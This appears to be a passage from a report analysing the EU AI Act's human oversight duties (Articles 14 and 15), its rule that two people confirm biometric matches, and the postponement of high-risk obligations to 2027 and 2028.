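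Article 14 of the Act requires awareness, in proportion to the risk, but not alerts that interrupt people, although Li and colleagues cite the Act as one of the frameworks that increasingly require such alerts. It also sets no limit on how many wrong outputs people may accept. A company could argue that a training course or an on-screen notice is enough, even though the one-time notice in HAT-Lab worked poorly. The Act's cybersecurity rules, in Article 15, cover attempts to exploit weaknesses in the system, such as poisoning its training data, but do not explicitly mention attacks that exploit the person overseeing it.

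The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule does not specify how many false matches the reviewers must catch.

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
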